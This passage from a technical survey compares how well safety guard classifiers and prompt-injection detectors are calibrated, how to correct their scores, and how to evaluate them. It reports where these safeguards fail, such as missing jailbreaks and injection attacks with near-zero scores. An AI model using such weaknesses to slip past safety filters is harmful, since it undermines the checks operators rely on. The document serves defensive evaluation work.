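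The same thing happens in reverse on harmless data. The smallest Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in one of Lek and colleagues' test sets, and its ECE there was 65%.

### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar chatbots

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on 602 HarmBench examples that include jailbreak prompts. For the six guards that can label both prompts and responses, ECE averaged 51% on the prompts and 20% on the responses. They suggest this is because jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do.

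WildGuard's result on these prompts is odd, with an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of labels, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the ECE. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, at least 21.5 points come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. WildGuard apparently caught many jailbreaks with scores not far above 0.5, and an operator who raised the threshold to reduce false alarms could miss them.

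Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala, while the original Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. Liu and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own Llama models, which fits the low figure for Llama 2. But each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 responses, so chance probably accounts for some of the variation.

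### A blank message and the word "unsafe"

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the guards a message containing only a space and then one containing only the word "unsafe". The table shows the probability, in percent, of a "safe" verdict.

| Guard | Space | "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 |
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 |
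| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 53.1 | 16.5 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 29.4 | 9.5 |

A high probability of "safe" is reasonable for a blank message, but the defensive Aegis Guard gives it only 29.4% and so flags a message with no content. The word "unsafe" requests nothing harmful either, but it made the original Llama Guard switch its verdict. These probes show that a single word can change a score greatly, but they don't measure calibration, because users rarely send such messages.

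To test response classification, Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's answer with a space. An empty answer is safe whatever the user asked, but Llama Guard 3's score for the response still depended largely on the prompt. It gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

Lek and colleagues found the same problem with real text. They attached 250 safe responses first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. Changing the prompt raised the unsafe probability by 39 points for Qwen3Guard and 29 for WildGuard, but by less than two for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses.

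### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares guards with general-purpose models on the same texts. It uses about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, so that a model could not do well by flagging everything. The general-purpose models answered A for "flag" or B for "do not flag", and Hu read their scores from these letters in the same way as the guards' scores from their verdict tokens. The guard comparison leaves out the benchmark that asks for moral judgements about everyday actions.

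| System | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Aegis Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |

Aegis Guard and WildGuard have an advantage because two of the benchmarks share data with their training sets. On data without documented overlap, the four guards' ECE averages 13%, still lower than the general-purpose models' 20.5%.

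Part of that gap comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 85% of the benign items. Without it, the general-purpose average falls to about 17%, calculated from Hu's figures for each benchmark. The largest of the six, Qwen2.5-32B, had an ECE of about 14%, lower than Llama Guard 3's or ShieldGemma's. However, Hu treats this model's results as only indicative because the runs mixed numerical precisions.

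Hu also asked the general-purpose models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six, the stated number was better calibrated than the token probability. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, ECE fell from 19.5% to 8.6%. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes similar findings for chat models and notes that alignment training may make their token probabilities less reliable. But the stated numbers were worse at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. Most guards write only a label block, so they cannot state a confidence.

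### What a pooled figure hides

An ECE pooled over all texts can hide which kind of error a model makes. Among the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo 2 had the lowest pooled ECE, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other.

Hu calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign items. For OLMo 2, it was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on benign ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones. Hu gives no such split for the guards, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma miss far more than they wrongly flag, so their calibration errors are probably concentrated on harmful items, as OLMo 2's are.

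However, even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high ECE on one class. Suppose a guard gives 100 texts an unsafe score of 0.8, and 80 of them are unsafe, so it is perfectly calibrated on these texts. On the 80 unsafe texts alone, its accuracy is 100% at a confidence of 80%, a gap of 20 points. On the 20 safe texts, its accuracy is 0% at the same confidence, a gap of 80 points. Computing ECE separately for each class mainly shows the direction of a model's errors, as the false-alarm and miss rates do.

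*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) gives a more extreme example from classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in documents or other untrusted text. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 6.2% on the whole set but 90.7% on the attacks alone. Attacks make up only 7.2% of the set, so missing every one with complete confidence would add at most 7.2 points to the overall ECE.

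The 90.7% is not conclusive by itself, because a detector that scored every document 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated on this set and still have an ECE of 93% on the attacks. The scores of the missed attacks are stronger evidence, because they averaged 0.01 or less across the three detectors and all the kinds of attack Biswas tested. An operator who sent only uncertain cases to a second check would have let nearly all of these attacks through.

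### Why guards are overconfident

One likely cause is the training loss, which keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the guard has learned the right answer. For a verdict token, the loss is −ln(probability of the correct verdict). If the correct verdict's logit is 5 higher than the other's, its probability is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. Doubling the gap to 10 raises the probability to 0.99995 and cuts the loss to 0.00005. Once a guard labels its training examples correctly, more training can therefore push the scores towards 0 and 1 without changing any verdicts.

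In principle, training with this loss can also produce scores that reflect uncertainty. If a guard were trained on many similar borderline texts, 60% of them labelled unsafe, a score of 0.6 would give the lowest average loss. But a model with billions of parameters can memorise the label of each text, and then scores of 0 and 1 give the lowest loss.

Hard labels, which record only "safe" or "unsafe", may make this worse because they discard disagreement. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, seven automated judges labelled about 563,000 chatbot responses, and their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote gives a 4–3 split the same label as a unanimous verdict. None of these studies trains the same guard with and without hard labels, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

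Guards may also rely on certain words as shortcuts. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time. The unsafe score often jumped from near zero to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, rather than rising gradually as they had expected. Moving the phrase within the prompt could also reverse the verdict. They attribute this to training on the verdict alone, which their own class-conditional guard avoids.

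A guard can also be well calibrated on data like its training set and badly calibrated elsewhere, because the texts or the policy differ. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 3.2% on one set of responses but 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation prompts. They used its strict mode, so part of the 26.9% may reflect a stricter policy than OpenAI's.

Differences between a guard's policy and a benchmark's can lower the guard's measured accuracy and make it look miscalibrated, even if its probabilities are accurate under its own policy. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and Hu found that the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14. An operator whose policy matched ShieldGemma's might find its probabilities much more reliable.

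Guard models can avoid overconfidence on this scale. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces a guard for text and images that outputs only a label, and reports an ECE of 4.3% for it.

### How much the measurement matters

Different teams report different calibration errors for the same guard on the same dataset. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues report 8.0%. On OpenAI's moderation prompts, the figures are 33.8% and 20.6%. Llama Guard 3's ECE is also about twice as high in Liu and colleagues' study on both datasets. Differences in templates, binning or software could explain these gaps, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

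Bins with few items inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated guard labels four texts with 80% confidence each, its accuracy on them can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and chance alone produces an average gap of 16 points between confidence and accuracy. This inflation affects Liu and colleagues' results for individual chatbots, where a few dozen responses are spread over as many as eight bins. Hu's pooled results, which cover about 1,400 items, are more stable. Switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of items changed ECE by at most 0.3 points.

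ECE also depends on whether texts are binned by their unsafe score or by the model's confidence in its verdict. Suppose that 80% of the texts with an unsafe score of 0.9 are unsafe, and none of those with a score of 0.1 are. Both scores are 10 points too high, so an ECE based on the unsafe score is 10%. But the model's confidence in its verdict is 0.9 for both groups, and if the groups are the same size, 90% of the verdicts are correct. An ECE based on confidence is then zero.

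Labelling errors also raise ECE. If 8% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a guard that is always right and 99% confident appears to be 92% accurate, with an ECE of 7%. Hu had two language models relabel a sample of the items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the original labels was 0.87 and 0.89 overall, but only 0.61 and 0.68 for items from the Aegis dataset.

The share of unsafe texts in the traffic may matter most to an operator, because a guard with an excellent ECE on a balanced benchmark can give very misleading probabilities where unsafe texts are rare. On Hu's balanced data, texts that a perfectly calibrated guard scores 0.8 are four times as common among unsafe texts as among safe ones. Suppose the texts within each class are similar in traffic like OpenAI's, where Markov and colleagues found 3.4% of samples to be undesired. The odds that a text scored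 0.8 is unsafe are then 4 × 0.034/0.966, or 0.14 to 1, so only about 12% of such texts are unsafe.

### Do classification heads do better?

Using a classification head doesn't prevent overconfidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that modern neural classifiers were often overconfident. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) tested three encoders from the GLiNER family, which includes GLiNER Guard, on finding names in text. Their ECE ranged from 24% to 47%, and they were overconfident at every confidence level.

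Kasa and colleagues got more favourable results when they trained several kinds of classifier to grade the sentiment of short texts. The encoder was well calibrated with any amount of training data, but a classifier that works by filling in masked words matched it only when data were plentiful. None of these tests involved moderation.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) trained two encoders to detect prompt injection, and both had an ECE of only 1.1%. They also ranked attacks above harmless texts almost perfectly, so the test texts were probably similar to the training data. But on a set of harmless prompts chosen to look like attacks, the encoders wrongly flagged 38% and 47%, and the one that flagged 38% gave about a third of the set a score above 0.9.

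Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, come closest to a direct comparison. They ran the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, the decision model Jev and GPT-5.5 on the same 47,611 texts, 88% of which were prompt-injection attacks. These are the results before any correction:

| Model | Attacks missed | Misses as a share of all texts | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 93.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 5.06 |
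| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 90.8% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 4.63 |
| Jev | 64.9% | 57.2% | 54.1% | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 17.1% | 15.0% | 22.1% | 0.66 |

GPT-5.5 has by far the lowest ECE, but this is weak evidence about the two designs. The third column, calculated from Lan and colleagues' counts, shows that the classifiers' ECE is almost exactly the share of texts that were missed attacks. The classifiers missed most of the attacks in the test and gave them scores near zero, so their ECE mainly measures how unfamiliar the data were. GPT-5.5 is also a much larger model, and Lan and colleagues asked it to write its probability as a number, so the test doesn't involve verdict-token scores.

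*Do Encoders Suffice?* compares encoders with Llama Guard on chatbot responses and credits the encoders with "more stable calibration behavior". It bases this on how many responses each model flagged and how many harmful ones it missed. Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5% of responses and missed 66% of the harmful ones, while one encoder flagged 4.8% and missed 42%, and the other flagged 13.4% and missed 15%. These are error rates at one threshold, and the study reports no ECE, Brier score or NLL. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses the word similarly when it links detectors' poor results under strict false-positive limits to calibration. If an operator sets the threshold to meet such a limit, recalibrating the scores without changing their order does not change recall.

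A fair test would be to train a classification head and a verdict token on the same moderation data, starting from the same model, and compare their calibration. We found no such comparison. The form of the score gives no reason to expect a large difference, because a verdict-token score is already a logistic regression on the last hidden state, and training on the same hard labels pushes both scores towards 0 or 1. The training data and the length of training may well matter more than the choice between a head and a verdict token.

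## Can poor probabilities be repaired, after training or by training differently?

An operator can often make a model's probabilities much more accurate after training, but usually needs labelled examples that resemble its own traffic. In published tests on guard models, corrections fitted on other data or made without labels helped little, and some made the probabilities worse. Training a model differently can also improve calibration, but few studies have tried this on ordinary guard models.

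### Five ways to correct a score

All five corrections start from d, the logit of the unsafe verdict minus the logit of the safe one. The uncorrected score is sigmoid(d).

Temperature scaling divides d by a single number, T:

score = sigmoid(d / T)

A difference of 6 gives an uncorrected score of 0.998. With T = 5, the score becomes sigmoid(6/5), or 0.77. The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled texts. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, but no score crosses 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold stay the same. At other thresholds, verdicts change unless the operator converts the threshold. With T = 5, a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.61.

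Temperature scaling also keeps the ranking of texts by unsafe probability when there are two labels, but may change it when there are three, as in Qwen3Guard-Gen. Suppose text A has logits of 0 for "unsafe" and −1 for each of the other labels, while text B has 0 for both "unsafe" and "controversial" and −10 for "safe". Text A has the higher unsafe probability at T = 1 (0.58 against 0.50), but text B does at T = 5 (0.47 against 0.38).

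Platt scaling adds a constant:

score = sigmoid(a × d + b)

The operator fits a and b to labelled texts by logistic regression. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The constant b can correct a guard that is biased towards one verdict. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 1, the unsafe probability of a text with d = −3 rises from 0.05 to 0.60, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

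Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for the function f that never decreases as d rises and that minimises

Σ (f(d_i) − y_i)²

where y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one. When a safe text scores above an unsafe one, the method merges neighbouring texts and gives them their average label. Five texts in ascending order of score, labelled safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, would get 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. No two texts swap places, but the second and third now tie. The example also shows why the method needs a lot of data, often a thousand labelled texts or more. With only five, it assigns complete certainty to three of them.

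Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator sends the guard a blank message and divides the score for each label by that label's score for the blank:

score = (p_unsafe / blank_unsafe) / (p_unsafe / blank_unsafe + p_safe / blank_safe)

This is the same as sigmoid(d − d_blank), so it shifts d by the same amount for every text. The method assumes that a blank message contains no evidence, so any preference for one label must be a bias of the model. This assumption is doubtful in moderation, because a blank message really is safe.

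Batch calibration replaces the blank message's scores with the average scores of a batch of unlabelled texts. A text then counts as unsafe if it scores above the batch average.

| Correction | Data needed | Ranking of texts | Verdicts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled texts | Same (with two labels) | Same |
| Platt scaling | Labelled texts | Same if a is positive | Can change |
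| Isotonic regression | Many labelled texts | Same, apart from new ties | Can change |
| Contextual calibration | A blank message | Same | Can change |
| Batch calibration | A batch of unlabelled texts | Same within a batch | Can change |

### What the corrections did for guards

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on the guards whose calibration they had measured. They based contextual calibration on the score for a message containing a single space. The table shows average ECE in percent before and after contextual calibration. The third column, calculated from their results, omits the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts. The last column gives the blank message's original unsafe score. After the correction, a text counts as unsafe if its original score is higher than this.

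| Guard | Seven prompt datasets | Five mixed datasets | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 → 25.8 | 19.7 → 17.8 | 0.245 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 → 20.0 | 20.7 → 22.0 | 0.011 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 → 15.4 | 19.2 → 19.9 | 0.095 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7 → 21.7 | 19.7 → 15.2 | 0.706 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0 → 21.8 | 15.5 → 15.7 | 0.469 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 → 24.1 | 18.1 → 33.7 | 0.005 |

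Contextual calibration lowered the average calibration error across seven datasets for every guard except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it works well for prompts. But two of those datasets contain only harmful prompts, so any extra flagging improves a guard's score on them. On the five mixed datasets, only the original Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis Guard improved.

Because the cut-off is so low, a prompt that WildGuard originally scored 0.02 scores 0.80 after the correction. Its ECE therefore rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation prompts, most of which are safe, though it fell to almost zero on the two harmful-only datasets. The correction made the defensive Aegis Guard, which flags even a blank message, less strict.

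Contextual calibration increased the average expected calibration error (ECE) of seven of the nine guards when they classified responses. MD-Judge's ECE, the lowest before correction, rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. On jailbreak prompts, the average ECE of six guards fell from 51% to 44%, which is still far too high for an operator to rely on the scores.

Batch calibration made all six guards worse on prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that the mix of safe and unsafe texts caused this, and the formula supports them, because it compares each score with the batch average. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, the average unsafe score is high, so many harmful prompts fall below it. WildGuard's ECE on that set rose from 4.4% to 25.2%. Ordinary traffic would cause the reverse error, since many harmless texts would exceed a low average.

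Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling by fitting each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and using the same temperature on the other datasets. Average ECE fell from 21.3% to 19.8% on responses and from 21.1% to 20.5% on prompts. However, the prompt average includes XSTest itself. On the other six prompt datasets, the average ECE was 22.0% before scaling and 22.1% after.

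### Does it matter where the fitting data come from?

Hu had much more success with general-purpose models. Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, fitted T on a random half and measured ECE on the other half. These are the averages over 20 random splits:

| Model | T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
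| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

Hu reports that temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama 3.1 remained the worst calibrated, probably because it flags most benign items. Temperature scaling can make those false alarms less confident, but it can't change them to "safe" verdicts. Hu did not rescale the four guards in the study, so these results don't show how well temperature scaling would work on them.

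One obvious difference between the two studies is that Hu fitted T on the same kinds of text as the test items. Liu and colleagues tried something similar in an appendix. They fitted T on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data and tested it on WildGuard's test set, with these results for prompts:

| Guard | Uncorrected ECE | T fitted on XSTest | T fitted on WildGuard data |
|---|---|---|---|
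| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

For response classification, the temperature fitted on XSTest made calibration slightly worse for two of the three guards, while the temperature fitted on in-domain data improved it for all three. In-domain data reduced ECE by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4, however, so they explain only part of the gap between the studies.

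Another likely cause is that Liu and colleagues capped T at 5. Five of Hu's six models needed a higher value. If the guards did too, the cap would have left them overconfident. A sample of 100 examples is also small compared with Hu's roughly 700, although fitting one parameter doesn't take much data.

The guards' errors were also very one-sided. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuard's test set but wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. At these rates, about 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were right, but only about 67% of its "safe" ones. Temperature scaling adjusts equally confident "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts by the same amount, so it can't correct this difference. Platt scaling, which Liu and colleagues did not test, could correct it because it adds a constant that raises confidence in one verdict and lowers it in the other.

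An operator with a few hundred labelled texts from its own traffic could easily fit both methods and compare them on texts held back for testing. It would have to refit both after changing the guard, the policy or the prompt template, since each can change the scores.

### Adjusting for rarer harm

When unsafe texts are rarer in the traffic than in the calibration data, the operator can adjust calibrated scores to match. If π_old is the unsafe share at which the score is calibrated and π_new is the share in the operator's traffic, the correction is:

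new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If a classifier is calibrated on data where half the texts are unsafe, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is unsafe. If only 1% of the traffic is unsafe, those odds fall to 9 × (0.01 / 0.99), or 0.091 to 1, a probability of about 0.08. A text in this traffic would need an uncorrected score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being unsafe.

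In terms of logits, the correction subtracts 4.6 from every d, so the ranking stays the same, but far fewer texts will exceed 0.5. That threshold now flags only texts that are more likely unsafe than not, so an operator who considers a miss worse than a false alarm would want a lower one.

The correction has to follow temperature scaling and can't replace it. Suppose again that d is 6 and that the guard needs T = 5 to be calibrated on balanced data. If 1% of texts are harmful, the correction turns the raw score of 0.998 into 0.80 and the calibrated score of 0.77 into 0.03. Skipping temperature scaling would therefore make a text that is very probably harmless look dangerous.

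The operator also needs to know the new share. If reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen texts and find 10 unsafe, the true share could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected probability for the 0.90 score would then be between about 0.04 and 0.14.

The formula assumes that only the share of unsafe texts has changed, and that the unsafe texts in the traffic resemble those in the calibration data. This assumption often fails, because benchmarks contain many blatant requests and jailbreaks that are uncommon in ordinary traffic. Fitting Platt scaling on a random sample of real traffic avoids the assumption and accounts for the unsafe share automatically, but it requires enough unsafe examples. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, finding 100 such examples means labelling about 10,000 texts.

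### Training on ordinary and soft labels

The simplest change in training is to fine-tune the model on a small number of relevant labels. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, did this with three general-purpose Qwen3 models and 500 of OpenAI's moderation prompts, then tested them on the rest. One version of each model learned to output the correct verdict token directly. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for a correct verdict after written reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

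| Model | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2%, 16.2% | 83.7%, 3.5% | 87.8%, 12.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.1%, 24.3% | 87.5%, 5.3% | 89.0%, 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8%, 17.3% | 88.1%, 3.9% | 88.8%, 10.7% |

The improvement partly carried over to XSTest, which the models had not trained on. Training on verdicts reduced ECE there from 15–23% to 7–12%. Reinforcement learning produced slightly more accurate models, but nearly all their verdicts still had a confidence close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues then changed the reinforcement learning so that it also adjusted the verdict token's probability. This reduced ECE by up to 9 points and left accuracy about the same.

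These results weaken the idea that hard labels cause overconfidence, since the well-calibrated versions were trained only on hard labels. Guards' much longer training may matter more. Yaldiz and colleagues did not start from an existing guard, so it is uncertain whether training one on 500 local labels would repair its probabilities.

Label smoothing is a standard way to discourage extreme scores. It replaces a target of 1 with, for example, 0.95, and a target of 0 with 0.05. For a target q, the training loss is

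loss = −q ln(score) − (1 − q) ln(1 − score)

which is lowest when the score equals q. With q = 0.95, the best value of d is 2.9, and anything higher increases the loss. The drawback is that smoothing adds the same doubt to instructions for a bomb as to a borderline insult.

Soft labels can express a different amount of doubt about each text. If four of seven judges call a response unsafe, the target can be 4/7, or 0.57. A guard trained on such targets learns to predict the share of judges who would object, which is useful for finding borderline texts. But judges can also disagree because the policy is vague or they were careless, so the predicted share isn't always the probability that a text breaks the rules.

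In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) obtained soft labels in another way. Their guard uses the first few tokens of an answer to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be unsafe. To create each target, they had a chatbot continue the same opening 16 times and a judge model label the results. If 4 of the 16 answers were unsafe, the target was 0.25. Because the sample is so small, the targets are noisy, and typically differ by about 0.07 from those based on 128 continuations.

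ProbGuard's ECE averaged 3.7% over nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, compared with 13.1% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of 13 alternatives. ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in one combination. The comparison favours ProbGuard because Huang and colleagues measured ECE against the same kind of estimate that they had trained ProbGuard to predict, with no human labels for the sampled answers. Most of the other guards instead estimate whether the text so far is unsafe, so they should give a harmless opening to a dangerous answer a low score, while ProbGuard should give it a high one.

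Unlike other guards, ProbGuard also receives the probabilities of the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens at each step. These probabilities seem to matter less than the soft labels. A version that received only the tokens had an ECE of 1.8% in one test and 4.1% in another, compared with 2.5% and 2.8% for the full version.

### Training for consistent scores

A guard can also give very different scores to sentences with the same meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard assigned one refusal a 0.98 probability of being safe and a reworded version 0.41, so at least one of the scores must be badly wrong.

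Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase each response, then trained the guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. The loss is the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and a common target, so the method needs no safety labels. Using the mean or median score as the target biased the guards towards "safe" and reduced their accuracy, so they chose the target based on the shape of the score distribution. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, they used the 25th percentile of the safety scores, which kept those few from raising the target.

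Pinneri and Louizos tested the method on six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the average rate at which a paraphrase changed the verdict fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. ECE fell by up to 40% across the guards, a reduction they describe as comparable to that from temperature scaling. They also found that correcting the scores after training made the scores more consistent across paraphrases.

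Consistency doesn't guarantee calibration, since a guard that gave every text a score of 0.99 would be perfectly consistent. Consistency probably helps because some extreme scores depend on incidental wording, and a common target moves them closer to the scores of similar sentences.

### LLaDA-Guard

Lek and colleagues changed what the guard predicts. Their class-conditional guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text is under each label with a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Its score is a log-likelihood ratio:

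s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

The guard scores a prompt's tokens with only the label as context. For a response, the context also includes the user's prompt, whose tokens are not scored. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, sigmoid(s) is the probability that the text is unsafe. For traffic that is 1% unsafe, the operator would first subtract 4.6 from s, as with any other guard.

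The model can't calculate these likelihoods exactly, so it estimates them in four steps:

1. Put the label "unsafe" in the input and hide a random 15% of the text's tokens.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct hidden tokens, and scale the total up to the length of the whole text.
3. Repeat this with two more random selections and average the three totals.
4. Do the same with the label "safe", then subtract.

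If the averages are −212 for "unsafe" and −214 for "safe", s is 2 and the unsafe probability is 0.88. Because s adds up evidence from many tokens, it could become extreme for long texts. One part of the training loss counters this by treating sigmoid(s) as an ordinary prediction and penalising it when it differs from the label. The other part rewards the model for reconstructing the text under its correct label, so it has to learn from every token.

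Over seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It also had the best average Brier score and negative log-likelihood of the 13 guards. But its lead in ECE over Llama Guard 3, which generates an ordinary verdict, was small (0.0875 against 0.0951). LLaDA-Guard's advantage is that its calibration was rarely very bad. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven sets, and on OpenAI's moderation prompts its ECE was 0.160, more than twice Llama Guard 3's 0.071.

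The method needs six passes per decision (three for each label), where an ordinary guard needs one. The passes are independent, so a GPU can run them together, but they still require about six times the arithmetic. For a 512-token text and an 8-billion-parameter model, the minimum time on an A100 rises from 26 ms to almost 160 ms. Calibration on a validation set was better with several random selections than with one, so an operator who used fewer to save time would probably lose some of the benefit.

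It isn't clear how much of LLaDA-Guard's better calibration comes from its scoring method, rather than from its base model or its 40,000 training examples, half of them safe and half unsafe. In an appendix, Lek and colleagues used the same trained weights to predict a verdict token directly. This lowered average F1 by about four points and reduced AUPRC, but they don't report ECE for this version. The weights had also been trained on reconstruction, so the direct version never had the training that an ordinary guard gets.

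## What do AUROC, AUPRC, F1 and recall at a fixed false-positive rate show, and what do they hide?

AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a guard's scores rank unsafe texts above safe ones. F1 measures the guard's decisions at a single threshold. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) measures how much unsafe text the guard catches when the operator limits false alarms. A guard can lead on one of these metrics and trail badly on another, and none of them measures calibration.

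### Calculating the metrics from six scores

Suppose a guard gives these scores to three unsafe and three safe texts:

| Score | True label |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Unsafe |
| 0.70 | Unsafe |
| 0.60 | Safe |
| 0.40 | Unsafe |
| 0.20 | Safe |
| 0.05 | Safe |

As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the guard flags the texts one by one, starting with the highest score. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR at every step. In this example, recall reaches 2/3 before the first false alarm. The FPR then rises to 1/3, recall rises to 1, and the last two flags are false alarms.

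AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the share of unsafe–safe pairs in which the unsafe text has the higher score, with ties counting as half. There are nine pairs here. The unsafe texts at 0.95 and 0.70 each outscore all three safe texts, and the one at 0.40 outscores two:

AUROC = (3 + 3 + 2) / 9 = 0.89

Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUPRC is the area under a different curve, which plots precision against recall. A common way to calculate it, called average precision, is to note the precision each time the guard flags another unsafe text, then take the average:

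AUPRC = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92

Recall at 1% FPR is the highest recall that any threshold achieves with an FPR of at most 1%. With only three safe texts, a single false alarm raises the FPR to 33%, so only thresholds with no false alarms qualify. The guard's recall at 1% FPR is therefore 2/3.

### Why a high AUROC says nothing about calibration

Any strictly increasing change to the scores keeps the texts in the same order, so AUROC, AUPRC and recall at 1% FPR don't change. For example, dividing all six scores by 100 keeps AUROC at 0.89. But the guard then flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5, so its F1 falls from 0.67 to 0. The average score is about 0.005, although half the texts are unsafe.

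A badly calibrated guard can therefore still have a high AUROC, and temperature scaling can't raise the AUROC of a two-label guard.

### AUPRC and F1 in the LLaDA-Guard comparison

Lek and colleagues report both AUPRC and F1 for LLaDA-Guard and 12 other guards, averaged over six datasets that contain safe and unsafe texts. They calculate F1 at a threshold of 0.5 because an operator often doesn't know how common unsafe texts will be and so can't choose the best threshold in advance. The last column below shows how often each guard wrongly flagged prompts from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

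| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 94.06 | 82.75 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 92.73 | 84.83 | 23.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 92.66 | 84.91 | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 87.68 | 74.57 | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 87.34 | 78.05 | 5.2% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 77.25 | 35.28 | 2.5% |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 71.83 | 35.65 | 2.0% |

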